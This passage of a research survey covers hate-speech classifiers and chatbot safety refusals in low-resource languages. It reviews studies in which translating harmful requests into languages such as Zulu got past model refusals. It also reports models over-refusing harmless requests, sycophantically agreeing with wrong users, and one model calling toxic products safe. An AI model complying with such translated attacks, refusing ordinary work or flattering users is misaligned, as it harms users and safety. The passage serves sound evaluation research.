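In another test, Awal and colleagues trained on five European languages and tested on eight languages, four of them new to the classifier. With up to 2,048 examples per training language, HateMAML beat ordinary fine-tuning by 13 points with XLM-R but by only two with mBERT. Ordinary fine-tuning of XLM-R was unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.18 in Spanish across five runs, so avoiding failed runs accounts for much of the 13-point gain. When every language had training data, HateMAML's advantage was about two points for both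 models.

In *Cross-lingual few-shot hate speech and offensive language detection using meta learning* (2022), Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi found that meta-learning beat ordinary transfer learning in most comparisons and generally worked well with about 16 examples per class. Their hate speech experiments covered eight languages. Meta-learning is therefore most useful to a team with almost no labels of its own but access to datasets in several other languages.

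Small communities may not want to share examples of the abuse they receive. *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities* (Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2024) tested federated learning, in which each user's device trains a copy of the model and sends back only the changes to its parameters. A server averages the changes and returns an improved model. The researchers simulated four users, each concerned with hate speech against one group, in Afrikaans or Russian.

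Sharing improved macro F1 by one to six points over training alone when each group had nine sentences, but with three sentences it more often lowered it, by as much as 14 points. Google's Perspective did well in Russian, with scores of 0.75 and 0.81. It did poorly in Afrikaans, which it does not support, and a small model tuned on a handful of sentences often did better in that language. The test sentences were relatively easy because Ye and colleagues kept only those on which two native-level speakers agreed.

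### Fifty audio clips per language

Many people post speech instead of text, and some languages have little written material to train on. In *Towards Cross-Lingual Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Settings with Few-Shot Learning*, Sankaran, Farahbaksh and Crespi (2024) used untranscribed recordings of real conversations in ten Indian languages. Two pretrained speech models, Whisper and Wav2Vec, converted each clip into a list of numbers, and a small network learned from these lists by meta-learning.

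The network trained on all ten languages together, with 50 to 200 clips from each, or 500 to 2,000 in total. With the best method of preparing Whisper's output, average macro F1 across the languages was 0.80 with either 50 or 200 clips per language. With 50 clips, the score was 0.84 for Hindi and 0.71 for Tamil.

The sound of abusive speech may partly explain this very good result from so few examples. Sankaran and colleagues note that abusive speech often involves anger or a raised voice, and cite earlier work that detected abuse in the same recordings from acoustic features alone. Acoustic cues could carry over from Odia to Punjabi in a way that slurs do not, but they would help much less when someone calmly describes a minority as vermin. The flat curve also suggests that the network learned little about particular words from the extra clips.

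Of the five languages with a published baseline, four had higher few-shot scores, with the largest gain under four points, and Punjabi had a lower one. Sankaran and colleagues compared the baseline with their highest scores from several settings, which favours their method. The experiment also does not show what 50 clips would achieve in a language on its own, because each language had the benefit of clips from nine others.

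### Translating into English first

A developer can avoid labelling by translating each post into English and running an English classifier on it. This uses the best-resourced classifiers available, and improvements to them apply to every language the translation system covers. But a classifier can't detect abuse that the translation has removed. Facebook, for example, translated a Burmese call for murder into a sentence about a rainbow.

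Chala's audit of Ethiopian posts allows a rough comparison between tuning and translation. AfroXLMR, tuned on Amharic, caught far more of the hateful Amharic posts than Perspective did from translations, but only slightly more in Oromo, which it had not seen in tuning. The comparison somewhat favours tuning, because Perspective scores toxicity in general and the Amharic tuning set contained thousands of examples, not hundreds. But humans translated the posts, and machine translation would probably have done worse.

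In *AmericasNLI*, by contrast, even bad translations beat direct transfer, because XLM-R handled the Indigenous American languages poorly. Which method works better depends on whether the translation system or the classifier has learned more of the language, and a team can find out only by testing both methods on the same posts.

Developers can also translate English training data into the target language, which they do once, instead of translating every post into English. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) proposes this for languages with little or no task data. For toxicity, it uses about 13,000 English texts, only about 600 of them hate speech. Awal and colleagues caution that translating a large English collection can be expensive and the quality poor. The gain may also be small, as it was for hate speech in the Facebook experiments.

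### Languages with little pretraining text

The most serious objection to the learning curves is that they come from languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, which lack hate speech labels but not text. XLM-T was pretrained on all five languages that Röttger and colleagues studied, and each language also had its own model. The researchers say their advice assumes a model that covers the language.

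Many languages do not meet that condition. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that further pretrains language models on African languages, counted the tokens (the pieces a tokenizer splits text into) available in three large public text collections.

| Language | Tokens available |
|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 5.3 billion |
| Swahili | 2.9 billion |
| Amharic | 989 million |
| Hausa | 500 million |
| Tigrinya | 142 million |

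Afrikaans, one of the languages in Ye and colleagues' test, has 37 times as much text as Tigrinya. In a language like Tigrinya, both numbers in the learning-curve formula could be lower. The model would start with less knowledge of what the words mean, and it would learn less from each label because it could not generalise to related words. The curve measured for Spanish would need to be measured again for Tigrinya before being used there.

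An experiment from Southeast Asia gives some idea of how much pretraining matters. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on HateCheck-style statements that native speakers had checked, before and after tuning nine open models on labelled posts. Most languages had 5,000 posts for tuning, far more than few-shot tuning uses, so the results are a generous estimate of what a few hundred posts would do.

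One of the nine models, Pangea, had no Tagalog in its multilingual pretraining. Tuning on thousands of labelled posts raised its F1 in Tagalog from 0.54 to 0.68, still below the 0.77 that Google's Gemma scored before any tuning. The two models differ in other ways, so the missing Tagalog may not explain the whole gap.

The table compares averages for the nine open models with the best tuned model and with OpenAI's o3, which Ng and colleagues did not tune.

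| Language | Hateful posts in tuning data | Nine models before tuning | Nine models after tuning | Best tuned model | o3, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 50% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Tamil | 50% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Vietnamese | 50% | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Thai | 42% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Malay | 39% | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Indonesian | 29% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
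| Mandarin | 50% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

Tuning helped most in Tagalog and Tamil, where the models had started with the lowest scores. Ng and colleagues attribute the weaker results in Indonesian, Thai and Malay to unbalanced labels, and the pattern in the table fits that explanation. But the Mandarin data was perfectly balanced, and tuning on it produced the largest loss. The researchers suggest that the Mandarin tests contain disguised spellings that the tuning posts lacked, which would be another case of narrow training data. Before tuning, the models did worst on counterspeech, a weakness Chala also found in Amharic. After tuning, they still had difficulty with some types of statement.

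In five of the seven languages, untuned o3 beat every tuned open model, although the difference in Tagalog was tiny. OpenAI and its competitors have since released much stronger models. For languages that such models know well, a few hundred labels may now be more useful as a test set than as training data. A small tuned classifier is still cheaper for a platform that has to check every post, and in some languages tuning brings small models close to the performance of larger ones.

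The choice of model also matters in Bengali. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports tuning three open models on the same hate speech dataset while updating fewer than 1% of their parameters. Llama-3.2-3B reached an F1 of 92%, Mistral-7B 89% and Gemma-3-4B 80%. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) is more encouraging for small training sets, reporting on a three-billion-parameter guard model tuned on 1,000 samples. Its base model, Qwen, was relatively weak in Bengali and Hindi, but the tuned guard's accuracy was comparable to that of guards built on Llama models, which handled both languages better from the start.

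Few-shot prompting has improved too. The models that Lin and colleagues tested in 2021 often performed worse when given examples. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of Urdu written in Latin letters, adding examples to the prompt raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.56 to 0.67. But *PromptGuard at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), which tested 3 to 20 examples per label for Bengali hate speech, got its best result with three. It attributes this to long prompts distracting the model from the relevant examples. Prompting may therefore stop benefiting from new labels long before tuning does.

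All these languages have far more digital text than Tigrinya. Current models perform better than earlier ones before tuning in languages they handle well, and the results for Tagalog suggest that tuning can recover part of the lost performance in languages they handle less well. For languages with very little text, researchers still need to measure how detection improves with the number of labelled examples when the test posts come from a different source than the training data. The AfriHate dataset, which covers 15 African languages and dialects, provides labels for some of that work.

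## Chatbot safeguards in low-resource languages, from 2023 to 2026

Chatbots also have to recognise harmful text, because developers train them to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and other harm. These refusals are the first safeguard, and a guard model can add a second. In 2023, two research teams found that chatbots refused much less reliably in low-resource languages than in English. Tests in 2026 found almost no difference for most leading models, but still found large gaps for many smaller ones.

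### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into 12 other languages. People labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear.

| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Average of four high-resource languages | 3% | 95% | 1% |
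| Average of four medium-resource languages | 8% | 89% | 3% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

The paper's headline figure of 79% is higher because it counts every request that GPT-4 engaged with in at least one of the four low-resource languages. Counted the same way, the rate was 22% for the medium-resource languages and 11% for the high-resource ones. For someone who speaks only Zulu, the rate would be 53%. GPT-4 also didn't always give capable help when it engaged with a request, and some of the unclear answers came from misunderstandings, as when it took "script", meaning computer code, for the script of a play.

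In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers, rather than software, translate 315 English prompts into nine languages. With the English originals, these formed a test set of 3,150 prompts called MultiJail. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, counting those with more than 1% as high-resource and those with less than 0.1% as low-resource. GPT-4 judged English translations of the answers, and its verdicts agreed well with human verdicts in a smaller trial.

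| Unsafe answers | English | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Unsafe answers were about three times as frequent in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, much of that difference came from Bengali, where 28% of answers were unsafe. Swahili and Javanese averaged about 8%, less than the medium-resource group. GPT-4's rates were more even across the three languages, at 13% in Bengali and about 9% in the other two.

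Deng and colleagues also added an instruction designed to defeat safeguards. The unsafe rate then rose steeply in every language, reaching 72% for ChatGPT in English, and depended much less on how well resourced the language was. The language gap was clearest when people made requests without this instruction, including people who were not trying to bypass safeguards.

### Broad pretraining, narrow safety training

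Both teams proposed the same explanation. Chatbots learn many languages from their pretraining text, but developers then train them to refuse harmful requests using examples and human ratings that are mostly in English. A chatbot can therefore answer in languages in which it has had little training to refuse. Yong and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization".

If this is right, the risk should be highest in languages that a chatbot handles fairly well but in which it has had little safety training. GPT-4's results fit that pattern. Its Zulu was good enough for it to engage with half of the requests, whereas most of its answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. Better pretraining in a language could therefore make a chatbot less safe in that language until its safety training there also improves.

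Yong and colleagues could not test the explanation directly because they did not know what data GPT-4 was trained on. Deng and colleagues tried a remedy that follows from the explanation. They used a language model to generate safety examples in several languages and fine-tuned ChatGPT on them. This lowered the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests by about six percentage points, but it also made the model somewhat less useful.

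*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found similar explanations, along with a shortage of ratings from native speakers. One of the studies found that fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when the training data is harmless. A community that adapts an open model to its own language would therefore need to retest the model's safety.

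### MultiJail on newer models

In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), Lee, Maurya and colleagues from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute repeated MultiJail with 13 newer models. They collected two answers per prompt from each model, for a total of 81,900. In the low-resource languages, 24.5% of answers were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in the high-resource languages, which this time included English.

| Model | Developer | Unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus high-resource, in points |
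|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | −1.1 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Google | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | +8.8 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | LG | +9.4 |
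| Llama 3.1-8B | Meta | +17.4 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the gap has largely closed for frontier models, and it has for most of the large models in the table. They also state that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within one point, but Gemini 3 Pro is not. Mistral Large 3 is another clear exception to their conclusion. The overall difference of 2.3 points is a poor guide to any one model, because it averages eight models with no gap or a slightly negative one and a few with large gaps. Lee and colleagues call this difference statistically insignificant (p = 0.24), which is hard to reconcile with a sample large enough for an ordinary test to detect 2.3 points easily.

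Although the gap is small, the overall rates of unsafe answers are well above those of 2023. The two studies tested different kinds of models, however, and may have judged answers differently. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on its prompts or on similar ones.

The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* used 1,235 new tasks about national security and public safety in English and Korean. When the researchers reduced these tasks to short, direct requests, five closed models complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 points on average, while five open models complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points. Four of those five open models had shown no gap against low-resource languages on MultiJail, which is a reason not to rely on that test alone. Korean is only a medium-resource language, so the gap could well be larger in languages with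 less text.

Greater caution in a language can also lead a model to refuse ordinary users' harmless requests. Some models refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English, so part of their apparent safety in Korean was a general tendency to refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) attributes the near-perfect safety record of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to broad refusal, since the model also refused many harmless requests in every language tested. Yet a study that Lemofouet and colleagues describe found that the same model, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests would not catch that mistake, because the user's request is harmless.

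Refusals of everyday questions seem to be rare in newer models. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 medical questions to four models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o declined 2% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili. These were 14 of its 16 refusals across all nine languages. The newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of all questions, and Gemini-3-Flash declined none.

### When English is the least safe language

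Comparing unsafe rates by language can't show why a model failed. The model may be unsafe in general, the prompt may be hard to recognise as harmful, or a translator may have changed the prompt's meaning. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 MultiJail prompts ten times, producing 1.9 million answers.

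Their statistical model comes from educational testing, where researchers estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the pupil is a chatbot configuration and a correct answer is a safe one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the configuration's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language.
- β is how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English.
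- γ is the added difficulty of the language, the same for every prompt.
- τ is the added difficulty of this particular prompt in this language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

The sigmoid function σ turns the result into a probability, as in the classifiers described earlier. If α is 1 and a configuration's safety exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 3 in English, the configuration will answer safely 95% of the time. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, that falls to 92%. If Swahili also adds 2 to the difficulty of this particular prompt, it falls to 62%.

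A general problem with Swahili would raise γ, while a problem with one prompt would raise only that prompt's τ. But adding 1 to γ has the same effect as adding 1 to every τ, so both explanations fit the data equally well. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, they assumed τ was small unless there was strong evidence in the answers that it wasn't.

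English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from xAI's Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. This count overstates how broad the pattern is, because settings of the same model behave alike. When the researchers kept only one setting per model, English was least safe for six of 16 models. With ten languages, English would be least safe for about one configuration in ten by chance. Outside the Grok family, it was least safe for six of 45, which is not far above that rate.

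Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the older studies. On a second test, XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time including eight from the GPT family. XSafety also relies on translation, so it does not fully rule out that the prompts lose some of their force outside English.

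Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it did not understand the requests. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to search Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension, such as a request for a translation or a reply unrelated to the prompt. They then recalculated the rates without those answers or any that the service had blocked.

| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
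|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |

Obvious incomprehension therefore explains very little of the difference. But the check would miss partial misunderstanding, because it counted any refusal or attempt to address the content as a genuine response. A model that identifies only the general subject of a Javanese request might give a vague, harmless answer and be counted as safe.

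The average rates also hide differences between prompts. After allowing for the general effect of each language, 44% of the prompts outside the reference set were harder to answer safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. Prompts about theft and weapons were especially common among those with the largest gaps. A few of these gaps came from mistranslation, such as when a question about stealing a car became one about heating it. Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, so they might refuse a request one time and answer it the next.

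### Refusal in smaller models

Results are much less encouraging for the smaller models that people can download and run themselves. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three of these models in 23 languages. The low-resource group was Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

| Harmful requests refused | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
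|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The models still refused few harmless requests in the low-resource languages, 9.8% on average, so they were not simply becoming more erratic.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found even larger differences between languages in Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 62% in Yoruba, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. These figures probably overstate how much the model helped, because Ivanova counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, including any that made no sense. Yong and colleagues put nonsensical answers in a separate category, which was the largest category in Hmong and Guarani.

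To find out why refusals fail, several teams have looked at the numbers inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a vector. Researchers average the vectors for harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones and subtract:

**r** = average **h**(harmful) − average **h**(harmless)

The result is often called the refusal direction, and adding it to a model's internal vectors makes the model refuse more. Ivanova added the English direction while Qwen processed requests in other languages, and compliance fell from 25% to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. An earlier study described the direction as universal across languages with good safety training. Ivanova's results suggest that it carries over better to some languages than to others, and least to those where the model's refusals are weakest.

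Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English direction appears in four African languages:

retained share = 100 × (**r**(language) · **r**(English)) / (**r**(English) · **r**(English))

A score of 100% means that going from harmless to harmful prompts in another language shifts the model's vectors as far along the English direction as it does in English. Zero means no shift along that direction, and a negative score means a shift the opposite way.

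The researchers built a prompt dataset called LoDNA in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English safety test, then rewrote each prompt to fit local usage. The table lists the retained share for the literal translation first and the localised prompt second.

| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1%, 1.9% | −7.4%, −7.6% | −1.2%, 0.5% |
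| Hausa | −0.6%, −2.9% | −1.6%, −3.7% | 1.0%, −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4%, −7.7% | 27.3%, 27.7% | −1.1%, −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7%, 2.4% | 5.8%, 4.9% | 8.6%, 6.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10% of the English signal. Localised prompts usually kept slightly less than literal ones, but the difference never exceeded about three points. Changing the language mattered far more than localising the wording. However, some prompts were only lightly localised (in one Swahili pair, only the word for "fake" differs), so the experiment provides little evidence about coded insults or local metaphors.

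### Does the model recognise the harm?

Aziz and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the models do detect harm in low-resource languages but often fail to refuse. They derived a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored each prompt by how far its vector lay along it. For most languages, a harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring above a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, often below the range in which the models refused.

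The two results are partly compatible, because one measures the size of the signal and the other measures whether it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose harmless prompts score about 0 in both languages, while harmful ones score about 10 in English and 1 in Amharic, so that Amharic retains only 10% of the signal. If the scores within each group vary very little, harmful and harmless Amharic prompts are still easy to tell apart, but a model that refuses only prompts scoring above 5 would answer both.

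This can't explain the negative shares. Oppong and colleagues' result for Amharic in Llama implies that harmful prompts scored lower, on average, than harmless ones, while Aziz and colleagues found the opposite in the same model and language. The teams used different layers and calculated the direction differently, but the prompts may matter more. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from unrelated datasets, such as a general collection of translated text for Twi. Their harmful and harmless prompts therefore also differ in subject and style, in ways that vary by language, and these differences could hide a signal that the model does have.

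Oppong and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure shows a correlation and can't prove that a missing signal causes a missing refusal. They add that the models' tokenizers break Amharic into many fragments, which may distort the vectors before any safety mechanism acts on them. Native speakers who read the models' answers found corrupted script in Amharic, and invented Bible verses and French replies in response to Twi questions. Those failures are more likely to come from misunderstanding than from a weak link between recognising harm and refusing.

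Aziz and colleagues' test is also limited because the harmless prompts in the original collection are ordinary instructions, which are easy to distinguish from requests for help with a crime. Separating hate speech from posts that quote it to object to it would be a harder test of whether the model understands the language.

### Model size and language coverage

Size accounts for some of the difference between the leading models and the small ones, because larger models tend to know more of each language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) scored the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. Llama's 8-billion-parameter version scored 4.48 in English and 2.67 in low-resource languages, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 4.80 in English and 4.01 in low-resource languages.

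But Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, had a gap of nearly nine points on MultiJail, while the far smaller Gemma-2-9B had almost none. Training in the specific languages seems to matter more than size. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong or who proposes something harmful. They gave six models of 7 to 24 billion parameters two written replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing, and recorded which reply had the higher probability under each model. This method avoids having to judge garbled answers.

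All six models agreed more often in the languages with the least training data, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. The increase ranged from 11 points in Llama 3.1 to 36 in Sarvam-M, the largest model. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 showed almost no increase in languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Hindi and Tamil, which Shah and colleagues attribute to training aimed at such languages. The increase was no smaller on safety-critical topics. For Qwen, it was 20 points on those topics and 18 on neutral ones.

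The choice of languages also makes the leading models look safer. Lee and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both relied on Bengali, Swahili and Javanese in their MultiJail tests, and these languages have many millions of speakers. Swahili has about 20 times as much text as Tigrinya in the public collections described earlier. A model that refuses as reliably in Swahili as in English may still fail in Tigrinya or Twi, which neither study tested.

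### Adjusting refusals with a few examples

If a model detects harm in a language but needs a stronger signal before it refuses, a few examples might be enough to correct it. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input. The classifier learns what harmful requests look like from high-resource languages, then uses a few labelled prompts in the new language to set its threshold. One or two harmful prompts and as many harmless ones often improved its F1 score. The hate speech classifiers in the previous section needed far more examples, but they had to learn a category from them rather than mainly set a threshold.

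The researchers then used the classifier to steer the model, strengthening the harmfulness direction for requests the classifier judged harmful and removing it for the rest. They scored each model by the percentage of harmful requests it refused minus the percentage of harmless ones it refused. The unmodified models averaged about 34 points in the low-resource languages. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, steering raised this average to 54.5, still well below the models' scores in high-resource languages. Qwen and Gemma improved even when the classifier had seen only high-resource languages, while Llama benefited from examples in the language itself.

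Extra examples from another low-resource language sometimes work as well as examples from the language being tested. Gemma's classifier averaged an F1 of 0.91 with either, but Llama's score fell from 0.80 to 0.63 when the examples came from another language. A community without labelled prompts could therefore try borrowing some from another language, but it would still need prompts of its own to test whether they worked.

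## Datasets and tests written by speakers of the language

To test a classifier in its own language, a community needs examples of harmful and harmless text in that language. Translating an English collection is the cheapest way to get them, but translations lack local insults such as the Basque *uso*. Whether a word is insulting can also depend on the region. According to Muhammad and colleagues, the Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

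A classifier without local knowledge can also misread harmless phrases. Singaporeans sometimes talk of jumping onto the metro tracks to express frustration. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Localization* that most of the classifiers they tested flagged the phrase as self-harm.

Translation systems sometimes change the harmful content they are given. Mustafa and Wu describe a Chinese and English safety test for which ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe texts and altered others. Speakers can correct many of these errors. In another project they cite, a process that combined machine translation, rewriting by a language model and human correction cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. But correcting a translation does not add subjects that the original test lacks. Researchers in Indonesia had to write new categories for regional separatism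 and for distortions of Pancasila, the national philosophy, because the widely used lists of harms included neither.

### Collecting and labelling AfriHate

AfriHate, which Chala used to tune an Amharic classifier, grew out of Masakhane, a community of researchers who build language technology for African languages. Muhammad and colleagues at more than 20 institutions published the dataset in 2025. It contains about 90,000 tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages and dialects.

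Twitter's search tool for researchers recognised only two of the languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team searched for tweets by keyword, account and location instead. Native speakers listed insults and controversial topics, and influencers asked their followers to add more through an anonymous form. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, speakers picked every tweet by hand, often from the accounts of public figures known for abuse.

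In a trial round, even these searches returned mostly harmless tweets in some languages, partly because of words like *aboki*. So in eight of the languages, speakers first picked out the tweets that looked abusive.

Commercial crowdsourcing sites have few workers who speak African languages, so the team trained its own annotators, three to 11 native speakers per language. Another native speaker led each group and checked its work. Annotators labelled each tweet as hate, abusive or neutral, and the team kept the majority label. For hateful tweets, annotators also recorded the target, such as an ethnic group or a political side.

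Muhammad and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that assumes random annotators would use every label equally often. With three labels,

κ = (P − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

where P is the share of pairs of labels that match. Kappa was lowest in Somali and Tigrinya, at 0.46, and highest in Kinyarwanda and Zulu, at 0.81. These scores mean that two annotators chose the same label 64% of the time in Somali and 87% of the time in Zulu. But the five languages with the highest agreement were all among the eight in which speakers had selected tweets beforehand. Muhammad and colleagues think that this selection raised agreement, so the Somali annotators may simply have had harder tweets.

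The classes are also very uneven. Swahili has 3,974 hateful tweets and Yorùbá has 150. In Tigrinya, annotators recorded a political target for 2,251 hateful tweets and a gender target for none, so a classifier tuned on this data would have no examples labelled as hatred of women.

### Tuning against prompting in 15 languages

Muhammad and colleagues used AfriHate to compare three approaches: few-shot tuning using SetFit, few-shot prompting of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and full fine-tuning of AfroXLMR-76L, a model pretrained on all 15 languages. The table gives macro F1 over the three classes. It leaves out one Swahili score because the published figures for that row duplicate those for Igbo.

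| Language | SetFit, 20-shot | GPT-4o, 20-shot | Full tuning on that language | Full tuning on all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian Arabic | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Amharic | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Hausa | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Igbo | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
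| Oromo | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Somali | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Swahili | 0.75 | 0.83 | – | 0.90 |
| Tigrinya | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Twi | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Xhosa | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Yorùbá | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Zulu | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The model tuned on all 15 languages beat GPT-4o in 12 of them, by 24 points in Xhosa and 18 in Tigrinya but by a point or less in Pidgin and Twi. GPT-4o did better in Algerian Arabic, Somali and Yorùbá. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might beat the tuned model in more languages. The fully tuned models had only one run each, so small differences may be due to chance.

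Few-shot tuning with SetFit did worst in nearly every language, partly because SetFit used an older base model. It was still improving at 20 shots. Its average score rose from 0.43 with five shots to 0.53 with 20, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.69 to 0.72.

The rare classes happen to test how well a model learns from a few dozen examples. Muhammad and colleagues state that every test set has at least 100 tweets of each class. If so, at most 50 hateful tweets in Yorùbá and 47 in Zulu remained for training and development. The model tuned only on Yorùbá had an F1 of 0.07 for hate, and the one tuned only on Zulu had 0.69. Adding the other languages raised the Yorùbá score only to 0.12 and the Zulu score to 0.80. A few dozen examples can evidently be enough in one language and nearly useless in another, and a team would have to label a test set to find out which applies to theirs.

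### Experts, forums and activists

AfriHate gathers existing posts, while the Amplify Initiative, a project of Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda, asks professionals to write new text. In a pilot in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda, the project trained 259 people, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, to write queries likely to draw a harmful answer from a chatbot (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2025, *Amplify Initiative*).

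A total of 155 experts contributed 8,091 queries through a phone app that checked for duplicates. One query in Chichewa repeats a belief that greeting a person with albinism causes madness. A test translated from English would probably not include this belief, and a chatbot that agreed with it could do serious harm.

However, more than 60% of the queries are in English. The other six languages (Akan, Chichewa, Igbo, Luganda, Nigerian Pidgin and Swahili) have fewer than 3,240 queries in total, an average of under 540 each. Checking queries in Luganda and Igbo was difficult because both languages have few digital dictionaries or other tools. Many participants would have preferred to speak rather than write. UbuntuGuard, a later benchmark for guard models, builds on these queries.

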